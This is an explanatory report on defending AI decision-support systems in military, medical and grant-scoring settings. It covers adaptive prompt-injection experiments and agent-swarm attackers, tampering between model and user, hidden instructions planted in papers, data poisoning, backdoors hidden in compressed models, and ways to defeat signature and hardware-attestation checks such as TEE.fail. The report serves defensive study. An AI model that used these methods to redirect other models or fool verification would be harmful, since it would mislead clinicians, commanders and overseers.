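Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to resist it, by running separate software that looks for suspicious text, and by restricting what the whole system can do. Until 2025 they mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks, although a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve well-known defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on a model with 4 billion parameters. Averaged across several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded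 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

Frontier models have improved since then, and fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised in a large public competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore built a stronger attacker. It consisted of 16 AI agents, in eight teams, that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. An attack succeeded if it made the target model take a particular action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a patient's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

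Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target, withstanding the attackers in 66 scenarios. The three older Gemini models withstood them in 1, 6 and 10 scenarios, and three open-weight models in 1 each. The results also depended on the attackers' ability. In the first 150 attempts, agents running on older Gemini models never defeated Gemini 4 Argon, while agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios. A defence that passes current tests may therefore fail against more capable attackers in the future.

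These results are for models without the protective software that normally surrounds them, which the researchers had switched off for Gemini. In a separate test with that software on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The same model had withstood only one scenario in the main test. The two tests differed too much to show how much of the improvement came from the protective software, but the main figures are clearly not the failure rate of a complete product.

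The attackers also saw the result of every attempt, which not every real attacker can do. An enemy who plants a false report at the officer's headquarters will probably never see the strike list. The enemy could rehearse on a similar model, but the competition's attacks had a low success rate on newer models, which suggests that rehearsed attacks often fail on a different target. Someone who can submit many benefit applications and see each decision is much more like the attackers in the experiment.

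*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks meant to make the model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well for secrets because the developer knows exactly what must not appear. But a wrongly ranked patient looks like any other entry in the triage queue, so there is no forbidden text for the code to find.

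### Tampering between the model and the user

The software around a model collects the facts, writes the question and interprets the reply, and an adversary can corrupt any of these steps.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, an October 2026 paper, studied this with Jev, a commercial model that returns structured answers such as the probability of "yes". Other language models prepared Jev's input and interpreted its output. The whole chain has five steps:

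s = E(x), q = Q(s, π), r = J(s, q), e = I(s, q, r), y = F(e, π)

Here x is the source document and π is the organisation's policy. The first component extracts the relevant facts, s, which the paper calls the state. The second writes a question, q, and Jev gives an answer, r. The third component interprets this answer as evidence, e, and a fixed rule turns the evidence into a decision, y.

Dong and colleagues identify three boundaries at which the decision can go wrong: the state may not match the source, the question may not match the intended decision, or the evidence may not come from an answer to the current request. They compromised one component at a time and protected everything else, including the source document, the policy, the final rule and Jev. Their cases were invented decisions about eligibility and permission, such as whether somebody's licence to operate a machine was still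 valid.

| Boundary | What the compromised component did | Wrong decisions | Check that stopped the attack | Valid cases the check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Moved an expiry date by up to five days | 6 of 6 | Compare the extracted facts with the source | 33 of 36 |
| Question | Asked whether to withhold permission instead of whether to grant it | 11 of 12 | Confirm that "yes" means approval | 12 of 12 |
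| Output | Reused a genuine answer from before the record changed | 12 of 12 | Match the answer to the current request | 12 of 12 |

For each wrong decision in the table, Jev had correctly answered the question it received. In the twelfth question case, Jev made a mistake of its own, so the researchers did not count that case as a successful attack. They then repeated all three attacks on 36 more cases with different rules, and every attack produced a wrong decision.

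Weaker checks missed most of the attacks. A check that the question still reflected the policy approved 11 of the 12 reversed questions, because all the policy's conditions were still in the wording. A check that the answer came from Jev approved all 12 outdated answers. An auditor who saw only the selected question and answer would also have found nothing wrong, because the later change to the record was not part of that exchange. The comparison with the source worked, but it also rejected three valid cases out of 36, which somebody would have to review by hand.

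The experiment started with the adversary in control of a component, so it doesn't show how likely that is or how often such attacks occur. The researchers also chose cases in which a small change could reverse the decision. But the mechanism applies readily to the triage queue. The software could send the model an old blood pressure, ask whether a patient can safely wait and treat "yes" as a sign of urgency, or attach that morning's answer to a patient who has since deteriorated. In each case, the clinician would see a genuine answer from the approved model.

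Tampering can also start on the user's computer. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in a web browser that added hidden text to the user's message before it reached the model. They used only the thalidomide scenario and ran it five times on each of three leading models of 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. None recommended it without the added text.

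### Cases outside the laboratory

Prompt injection has the clearest record of real use. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers so that any language model reviewing them would praise them. This was an attack on decision support, because an editor who relied on such a review would still make the final choice.

OODA Loop's trade-press article *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* cites reports that Russia is trying to contaminate the online information that AI systems consume. The stated aim is for future models to learn falsehoods, which would be training-data poisoning, but a system that searches the web could also retrieve them today. The article does not measure whether the effort has changed any model's answers.

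Armies have long used decoys to deceive human observers. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, for example, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German intelligence. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, machine learning now makes machines, including decision-support systems, a target of such deception too. There is much less public evidence that a decoy has fooled a particular targeting model, and armies have good reason not to publish it.

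The evidence for adversarial images comes mainly from experiments. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* gives a hypothetical example of a pattern on a vehicle that makes a drone mistake it for civilian infrastructure. The three attacks in *DICE* are also experimental. Break-ins to ordinary software, however, are common, and the National Academies warn that they may be a larger risk to military AI than the newer attacks. An adversary who has broken into a hospital's network to demand a ransom could use the same access to change a triage recommendation.

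Nobody has a reliable count of such attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how common prompt injection is in practice. A successful attack may also look like an ordinary model error and so go uncounted.

### Data as a military target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco argue that the growth of AI analysis lets armed forces use data corruption as a military strategy. An enemy who can falsify enough of the data behind decisions on targets, logistics or cyber operations may be able to influence those decisions without gaining access to the headquarters or its model. Hershkovitz (2026) also treats corrupted data as a national security risk in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

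Both sides in a war can use this strategy. Bresnick and Probasco note that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. A country doesn't need a system as large as Maven to gain from such software, or to be misled through it. It is uncertain how well the strategy would work, because the experiments measure how false data affects a single model's answer, whereas a headquarters can compare several sources before it acts.

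Bresnick and Probasco also warn that the consequences for civilian uses of data could be profound. Civilians rely on many of the same sources that military analysts can use, including commercial satellite images, ship positions, maps and news reports. If a state falsified ship positions to hide a naval movement, the same false positions could reach port authorities and insurers. Their software might then give bad advice, and they would have little reason to suspect an attack because they were not its target.

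## What does a signature on a model prove?

A digital signature on a model lets a user check that its files are the ones a particular person or organisation signed. The check can therefore detect whether an adversary has edited the weights or swapped in a different model between the developer and the server.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format for model signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The format treats a model as a folder of files, so it works for both small image classifiers and large language models.

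### Signing and checking a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model is signed. The signing program hashes the files in the model's folder, such as the weights and settings, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest and signature go into a separate file that is distributed with the model, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

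A user's program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), software that implements the format. Suppose the manifest M lists the hashes h₁ to hₙ of the files f₁ to fₙ, σ is the signature, pk is the signer's public key and H is the hash function. The model passes if

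Verify(pk, M, σ) = valid, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every i.

A toy model for the strike list has three files, each containing only the characters shown in the table. The developer signs a manifest that lists the three files' SHA-256 hashes. An adversary then changes the model's single weight from 2 to 3. The table gives the first eight characters of each hash.

| File | Signed contents | Hash in the manifest | Contents on the server | Recomputed hash |
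|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | d4735e3a | 3 | 4e074085 |
| Settings | 10 | 4a44dc15 | 10 | 4a44dc15 |
| Vocabulary | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |

The manifest is unchanged, so its signature is still valid. But the first file no longer matches its entry in the manifest, so verification fails and the server should refuse to load the model. If the adversary also changed that entry to 4e074085, the signature would no longer match the manifest, and making a new valid signature requires the developer's secret key.

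The adversary could instead sign the altered manifest with a different key. The signature would then be mathematically valid, and the check would fail only if the officer's staff had told the program whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models the exact email address that must appear as the signer.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on one of those Granite models (2 billion parameters). After someone deletes the settings file, the program reports a signature mismatch. Red Hat also explains that the format signs one list instead of each file separately because otherwise somebody could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every file would still pass.

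Checking a model need not take long. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the hashing of 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, lengthening delivery from 37 minutes to 57.

### Long-lived keys

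The traditional way to identify a model's signer relies on a key pair that the developer uses for years. The developer keeps one key secret and publishes the other, usually in a certificate that identifies its owner. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes this method, in which users download a certificate from the company's model catalogue and give it to the verification program.

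The user has to trust that the certificate is NVIDIA's and that nobody has stolen the secret key. Downloading the model, signature and certificate together weakens the protection, because an attacker who controls the catalogue could replace all three. A headquarters could avoid this by getting the certificate once, through a separate channel, and keeping its own copy.

Someone who steals the secret key can sign a poisoned model, and every check will pass. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) points out that theft also casts doubt on everything the key has ever signed. The developer then has to revoke the key, telling users to stop accepting it, and sign the sound models again with a new key. Revocation protects only those who receive the notice, and a server on an isolated military network may receive it late. Developers can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware security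 device, which the OMS software supports, but an insider who is allowed to use the device can still sign a bad model.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign models without a long-lived key. A developer, or an automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the key to that login and is valid for a few minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the event in a public log and discards the secret key. Users can check that the log's timestamp falls within those few minutes. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate's short lifetime is meant to avoid the need for revocation.

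In exchange, the user has to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the operator of the log. Someone who takes over a developer's GitHub account can obtain a genuine certificate in the developer's name. Sigstore acknowledges this risk and relies on the log to expose the misuse. Users' software must reject any certificate that is missing from the log, so the attacker has to leave a public entry that the real developer can find.

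A signing log exposes misuse only if somebody checks it. Sigstore leaves it to signers to watch for entries in their own names, and it warns that misconduct by its own services could go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs. The log makes a rogue insider's release visible only afterwards, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents it as a way to keep an insider from releasing models in a company's name. If a server loads the rogue model an hour after the insider signs it, and the company reads the log once a week, the model could rank targets for days.

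Sigstore is a poor fit for military networks with no internet connection. According to Kliukovkin, users have to reach its public services to verify a signature, so these networks must use ordinary keys or certificates and manage their own list of trusted signers.

### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. Kaggle, a platform for sharing models and datasets, creates a signature when a developer uploads a model and checks the signature on its own servers. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, explains this process in the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026).

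Fewer systems check signatures before they use a model. Maruseac said that software that loads models into memory, such as PyTorch, might in future refuse a model with a bad signature. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators still had to set up checks on downloaded models by hand.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. The add-on automatically verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. It checks only programs that staff have marked with a particular label, so if they forget the label, the model is not checked. Its developers described it as an early version, though Red Hat has since included it in a product. Kliukovkin has proposed building a similar check into KServe, a common platform for running models on Kubernetes. KServe's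 developers were still reviewing the design.

Operators also have to decide what happens when the signature is missing, because an adversary who controls the storage can delete it. In Kliukovkin's design, the model does not start if the signature is missing or the check itself crashes. The same adversary can then shut the system down by deleting a file, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than running an unverified model. In the triage queue, nurses would sort patients without the software until somebody restored the signature.

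Red Hat chose differently for agent cards, the documents in which AI agents describe themselves to one another. Its software rejects a card with a bad signature but accepts one with no signature, so that older cards keep working. This makes the change to signing easier, but until the software rejects unsigned cards, an attacker can get a false card accepted by leaving it unsigned.

Two sections of the annual US defence act address model tampering, but neither mentions signatures or hashes. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt an AI security policy that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework that contractors must follow, covering tampering and data poisoning. It also requires the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as its cybersecurity certification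 for contractors, but the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to verify models with hashes and signatures, but their guidance is not binding.

### What does not follow from a valid signature

A valid signature is evidence that the files are the ones this identity signed. This assumes that the signer still controls the key or account and that the program that checks the signature can be trusted. NVIDIA recommends verifying that program's hash before installing it.

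A signature does not prove that the training data was clean or that the model behaves well. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a saved copy of a model, from which training then resumed. If the training system signs its results automatically, it puts the company's genuine signature on the sabotaged model, as it would on a model that the company has unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

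A valid signature also doesn't prove that the model is the current version. Suppose the developer of the strike-list model learns that version 3 mistakes field hospitals for barracks, and releases version 4. An adversary who controls the storage could put version 3 back, and it would pass the check because its signature is still valid. Kliukovkin notes that the adversary could also substitute a different model signed by the same developer.

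Operators can prevent both substitutions by specifying the exact hash they expect, or by requiring the signed record to contain the right model name and version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of versions that the organisation has tested and approved. The registry needs as much protection as the models, because anyone who can edit it can approve version 3 again. Staff also cannot learn from it that version 4 exists if the adversary blocks the announcement. Kliukovkin does not settle how a server should check that its approved version is recent enough.

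Settings and prompts can change a model's output without changing its weights. OMS can cover settings files, but only those in the folder the developer signs. The hospital's standing instructions to its triage model are probably in another program the developer has never seen. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that signing the weights alone leaves templates and settings unprotected, a gap the operator can close by signing and checking the whole bundle. The hospital would therefore need to sign its own complete set of files, and sign it again whenever the instructions change.

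Finally, a signature on the files does not show that the model produced a given answer. Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, when the system starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter them after that check, and if the model's program then restarts without the rest of the system, it loads the altered files unchecked. A dishonest contractor could also verify the signed model and then answer queries with a cheaper one. Proving which model is running requires evidence from the machine itself.

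### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy instead of the files that the developer signed. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A third party often makes the compressed copy. Compression changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

A third party that compresses a model can sign the compressed copy. That signature identifies who made the copy but doesn't show that it is faithful to the original, as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Someone who inserts a backdoor during compression can still validly sign the result.

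An outsider can check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of GGUF models on the sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a common compressed format. None of the collections included all the information needed to repeat the compression. They all omitted the build environment, such as the compiler settings, and GGUF has no field for it.

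Some of the copies could be reproduced, however. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai first used only the published information and matched none of the main compressed files. When they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, seven of eight files matched bit for bit.

Liu and Tsai found that accepting a compressed copy that is only a close match leaves room for tampering, because honest compressions on different machines can also differ slightly. Changes scattered evenly across up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion parameters, could pass as normal variation. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change. One compiler setting removed the differences between the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, but the usual compression software does not apply it by default.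 Even an exact match shows only that the copy was made faithfully from the original weights, which could themselves be malicious.

### Signed records of training

Supporters of signing reply that the same method can cover the steps that produced a model as well as the finished files. A signed provenance record might list the hashes of the training data and the code, the settings, and the computer job that ran them. The signature then shows that a particular identity claims to have made these files from those inputs in this way. If the claim were false, it would at least be tied to a named signer.

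Such records would be especially useful after an incident. Maruseac describes a tool called GUAC that combines them and can list every model trained on a particular dataset. If a hospital learned that somebody had poisoned a set of patient records, it could use GUAC to find the affected triage models.

Systems for signing a record of how a model was made are only partly built. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs a training job and signs a record of the model, dataset and training parameters. The platform signs everything with a single key, so users have to trust whoever operates it. In July 2026 OpenSSF still planned to add signed datasets and combined records to the second version of its format. Maruseac said a model with a long history can accumulate dozens of separate signature files, and the group had not settled on a way to combine them. One proposal was to put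 each signed statement on its own line of a single document, but someone could then delete an inconvenient line.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), these include hashes, the author's signature, the models from which a model is derived and the origins of its datasets. A supplier can sign an incomplete list, and the buyer may have no way to notice what is missing.

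The link between a model and its training data is the hardest part to prove. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods lack an efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Without that binding, a developer can sign a clean dataset and train the model on a different one. A buyer could check by repeating the training run, but few could afford to for a large model, and small differences between machines might prevent an exact match.

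Even a truthful record can describe an unsafe model. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, its hash would correctly identify the poisoned dataset. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes releasing models only after checking signed claims about their training, says that subtle backdoors may still require task-specific tests. A record of the data and code would also not reveal the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random starting numbers, so the buyer would need proof that those numbers came from a source the supplier could not control.

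## Can hardware prove which model is running?

Remote attestation can show a customer whether a contractor's server has loaded the promised model, but the check is of little use if the contractor can alter the software afterwards. Attestation therefore usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEEs for servers, can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and is meant to stop all other software on the server from reading or changing it.

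### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a contractor runs the strike-list model on its own server, and the officer's headquarters wants to know what the server has loaded. The procedure that Bicakci (2026) describes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* comes down to four steps:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads into the TEE. The result is the measurement.
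2. Headquarters sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together, with a secret key that its maker has certified.
4. Headquarters checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with an approved value, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

The certificate stops the contractor from inventing a report and signing it with its own key. The comparison detects when a genuine processor has loaded the wrong model. Without the nonce, the contractor could run the right model once, save the report and keep resending it while running something else.

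Because the software has several parts, the processor combines their hashes in a chain:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the i-th component to load, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. A program that loads late can add to the chain but cannot restore an earlier value, so it cannot erase the evidence that it loaded.

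Anything the measurement leaves out can change unnoticed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives the example of an attack called BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, the server gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs. A malicious host can use these tables to change the virtual machine's protected memory. Google signs the measurements of its start-up firmware but publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer could confirm the firmware and still miss the attack.

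### Covering the GPU and the answer

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which the processor's own measurement does not cover. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a design from the University of Waterloo and two other universities, attests an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU together. The GPU produces its own signed report on its firmware and settings, which *PAL\*M* includes in the evidence sent to the verifier. If the operator connects an ordinary GPU, the report is missing and the check fails. The GPU also establishes secret keys with the protected virtual machine, which encrypt everything passing between them and tie it to that particular GPU.

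The weights often load after the virtual machine has started, so the start-up measurement does not include them. The program inside the TEE hashes the weights and adds the hash to the evidence. The verifier can trust that program to report the right hash because the start-up measurement includes the program.

The same program can tie an answer to the model that produced it. For a single question, *PAL\*M* signs the hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the answer, along with the nonce and the GPU's report. A strike list that somebody reorders on its way to headquarters will no longer match its signed hash, and yesterday's list sent again will have the wrong nonce. But these comparisons have to be made on a computer that headquarters trusts, and an adversary who controls the officer's screen can still display a different list.

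### Tying a test result to the model in use

Users learn little from a safety test if the company then serves a different model from the one it submitted. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits* by running the test inside a TEE. The auditor and the company each check the TEE's attestation. The auditor then sends the TEE the encrypted test, and the company sends it the encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

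When the company later offers the model to the public, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, its score, the question and the answer. The company can also compress the model inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of the original and the compressed copy. Users can then learn where a copy came from without repeating the compression, which avoids the problem Liu and Tsai found with compressed models.

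Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers may control the network, the server's software and even the physical machine, but they exclude attacks that only shut down the service. Users must trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. The claim about physical attackers looks too strong. According to the Ritual employee's review, the prototype's Amazon Nitro system does not encrypt memory and would not protect a customer from an Amazon insider with access to the machine.

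The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because Nitro offered no protected GPU.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores with a TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Four processor cores without a TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without a TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

The TEE more than doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. This brought the price to about 48 times that of the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a processor that has no TEE. At these speeds, a 400-token answer would take over three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds on the GPU. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

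### Attesting the training data

*PAL\*M* covers training as well as answers, so it can supply the link between a model and its training data that a signed record alone cannot prove. If the training program runs inside a TEE, it can hash the records it actually uses.

Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, however. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after the program has hashed it. The program also reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the results together:

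MSH = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(bₙ)

The program keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a very large prime number. In a toy example where three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 in any order, and the remainder is 6. If the operator swaps the record that hashes to 5 for one that hashes to 4, the product becomes 84 and the remainder 7. Each bᵢ includes the record's position in the dataset, so the operator cannot secretly answer a request for record 12 with record 90.

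The time that *PAL\*M*'s measurements add depends on how much other work the program does. Training a small model, GPT-2, took 425 minutes with the measurements and 401 without. Preparing a dataset, which needs little computation per record, took 379 seconds instead of 236. One answer from an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the program first had to hash the model's 15 gigabytes. With that step spread over a session of 50 questions, the total rose from 227 seconds to 256. For a system in constant use, such as the triage queue, the added time per answer would be lower still. These figures compare a TEE with and without the measurements, so they exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

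Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the adversary controls the server's main software, its disk and the network. They used a theorem-proving tool to verify that this adversary cannot forge the evidence. The proof depends on the Intel and Nvidia hardware being sound. It does not cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from traces such as timing (side channels).

### The cost of protected GPUs

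Running a model in a TEE no longer has to be slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. In well-configured systems, protection reduced tokens per second by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. Training speed on eight GPUs fell by 10 to 13%.

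However, standard software lost 30 to 40% of its speed in some set-ups. The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a simplified test that sent about 181 commands per token step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the step was only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

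### Attestation for grant applications

Bicakci applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide its scoring rules so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and rules it had announced.

Before scoring starts, the agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring rules, prompt and software, and puts it in a public log. When a proposal arrives, a separate program records the hash of the original file, removes hidden content such as invisible text, and hashes the cleaned version. The program also reports anything that looks like prompt injection. The TEE then loads the approved model and rules, scores the cleaned version, and signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurement, the time and the result. A human panel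 reads the scores alongside the original proposal and makes the decision.

An appeal board could use the bundle to check, without seeing the model's weights, that the scored file came from the applicant's submission, that the approved model scored it, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. But the cleaning step takes place outside the TEE, so the board would have to repeat it to be sure the program had not dropped a strong paragraph along with the hidden text. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps its own list of approved hashes, and prefers an independent custodian.

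The architecture is a design whose costs have not been measured. Its guarantee is also narrow. If the scoring rules favour applicants from famous universities, the bundle proves only that the agency applied those rules consistently.

### How TEE.fail defeated attestation

All these designs depend on the processor's attestation key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik showed that someone with physical access to a server could recover this key, using an attack they named TEE.fail. A conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarises the attack.

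Researchers built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The servers had all of Intel's updates and held its highest trust rating. From one of them, the researchers recovered the key that Intel's attestation depends on, and could then sign reports describing software that was not running. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which let their programs pass Nvidia's check while running on an unprotected GPU.

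On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered the signing key of a program inside a protected virtual machine, not the processor's own attestation key. According to the poster, the results affect nearly all server TEEs on sale at the time.

The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. If K is the encryption key, a the memory address and x the data, the encrypted value is

C = E(K, a, x)

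The same data at the same address therefore always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer who cannot decrypt anything can still tell when a value has returned. If a hospital encrypted each patient's urgency level this way, someone who watched one bed's entry for a month and knew the true level on a few of those days could work out the level on many of the others. A secret key can leak through similar patterns when a processor uses it in a calculation.

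An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption with every write. Intel dropped that feature from the server design to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that no software update can change the encryption in existing processors.

### The makers' replies and later attacks

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Both companies had excluded these attacks from the start because they designed server TEEs for data centres whose owners control who enters. But many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the machine's owner.

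Little had changed by late 2026. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. Intel has instead worked on a way to show who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard published in July, defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. According to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, the company has also released the first version of a tool that extracts a machine's identity for this purpose.

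Other attacks in 2026 used only software and needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious cloud host to read and change protected memory on AMD servers and to forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, which recovered the secret that AMD's older EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Makers can often fix such flaws with updates, but a customer has no protection until they do.

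### Guarded data centres and rented servers

TEE.fail is a smaller problem for an armed force that runs its own guarded data centre. An outsider cannot attach anything to the servers, and attestation can still expose an intruder on the network who has replaced the model. Insiders are harder to exclude, because the attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's review, and a maintenance technician might well have that long. In SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM, a related attack, the researchers also warn that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

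Guarding the building that houses a server does not stop an enemy from buying another server of the same type, recovering its key in private and using it to sign false reports. If headquarters accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, an intruder in its network could redirect the officer's queries to the enemy's machine, and the check would still pass.

Headquarters can prevent this by accepting attestation reports only from processors it owns. In Sakurai's design, an organisation issues a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the verifier accepts a report only if its number matches the certificate. A key stolen from another server does not work, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the other server's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting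 for the maker. The design assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's machines.

A customer who rents a cloud server cannot see the machine or list the provider's processors. An ordinary attestation report identifies the software but not where the machine is. According to the Ritual employee's review, Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a protected machine is in their cloud, but Google did not do so for its standard protected virtual machines. With smaller hosting companies, a customer cannot tell from the report whether the machine is in a locked data centre or on an attacker's premises.

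*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the missing evidence from a second chip. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, which separately records how the machine started, and the cloud provider can certify the modules in its own data centres. The processor and the module measure some of the same software, so a verifier can compare their reports. If an attacker runs the model on a server at home and submits a module's report from a real data centre, the two reports should not match. Rezabek and colleagues proved that their protocol resists such attacks even when the attacker controls the server's main software.

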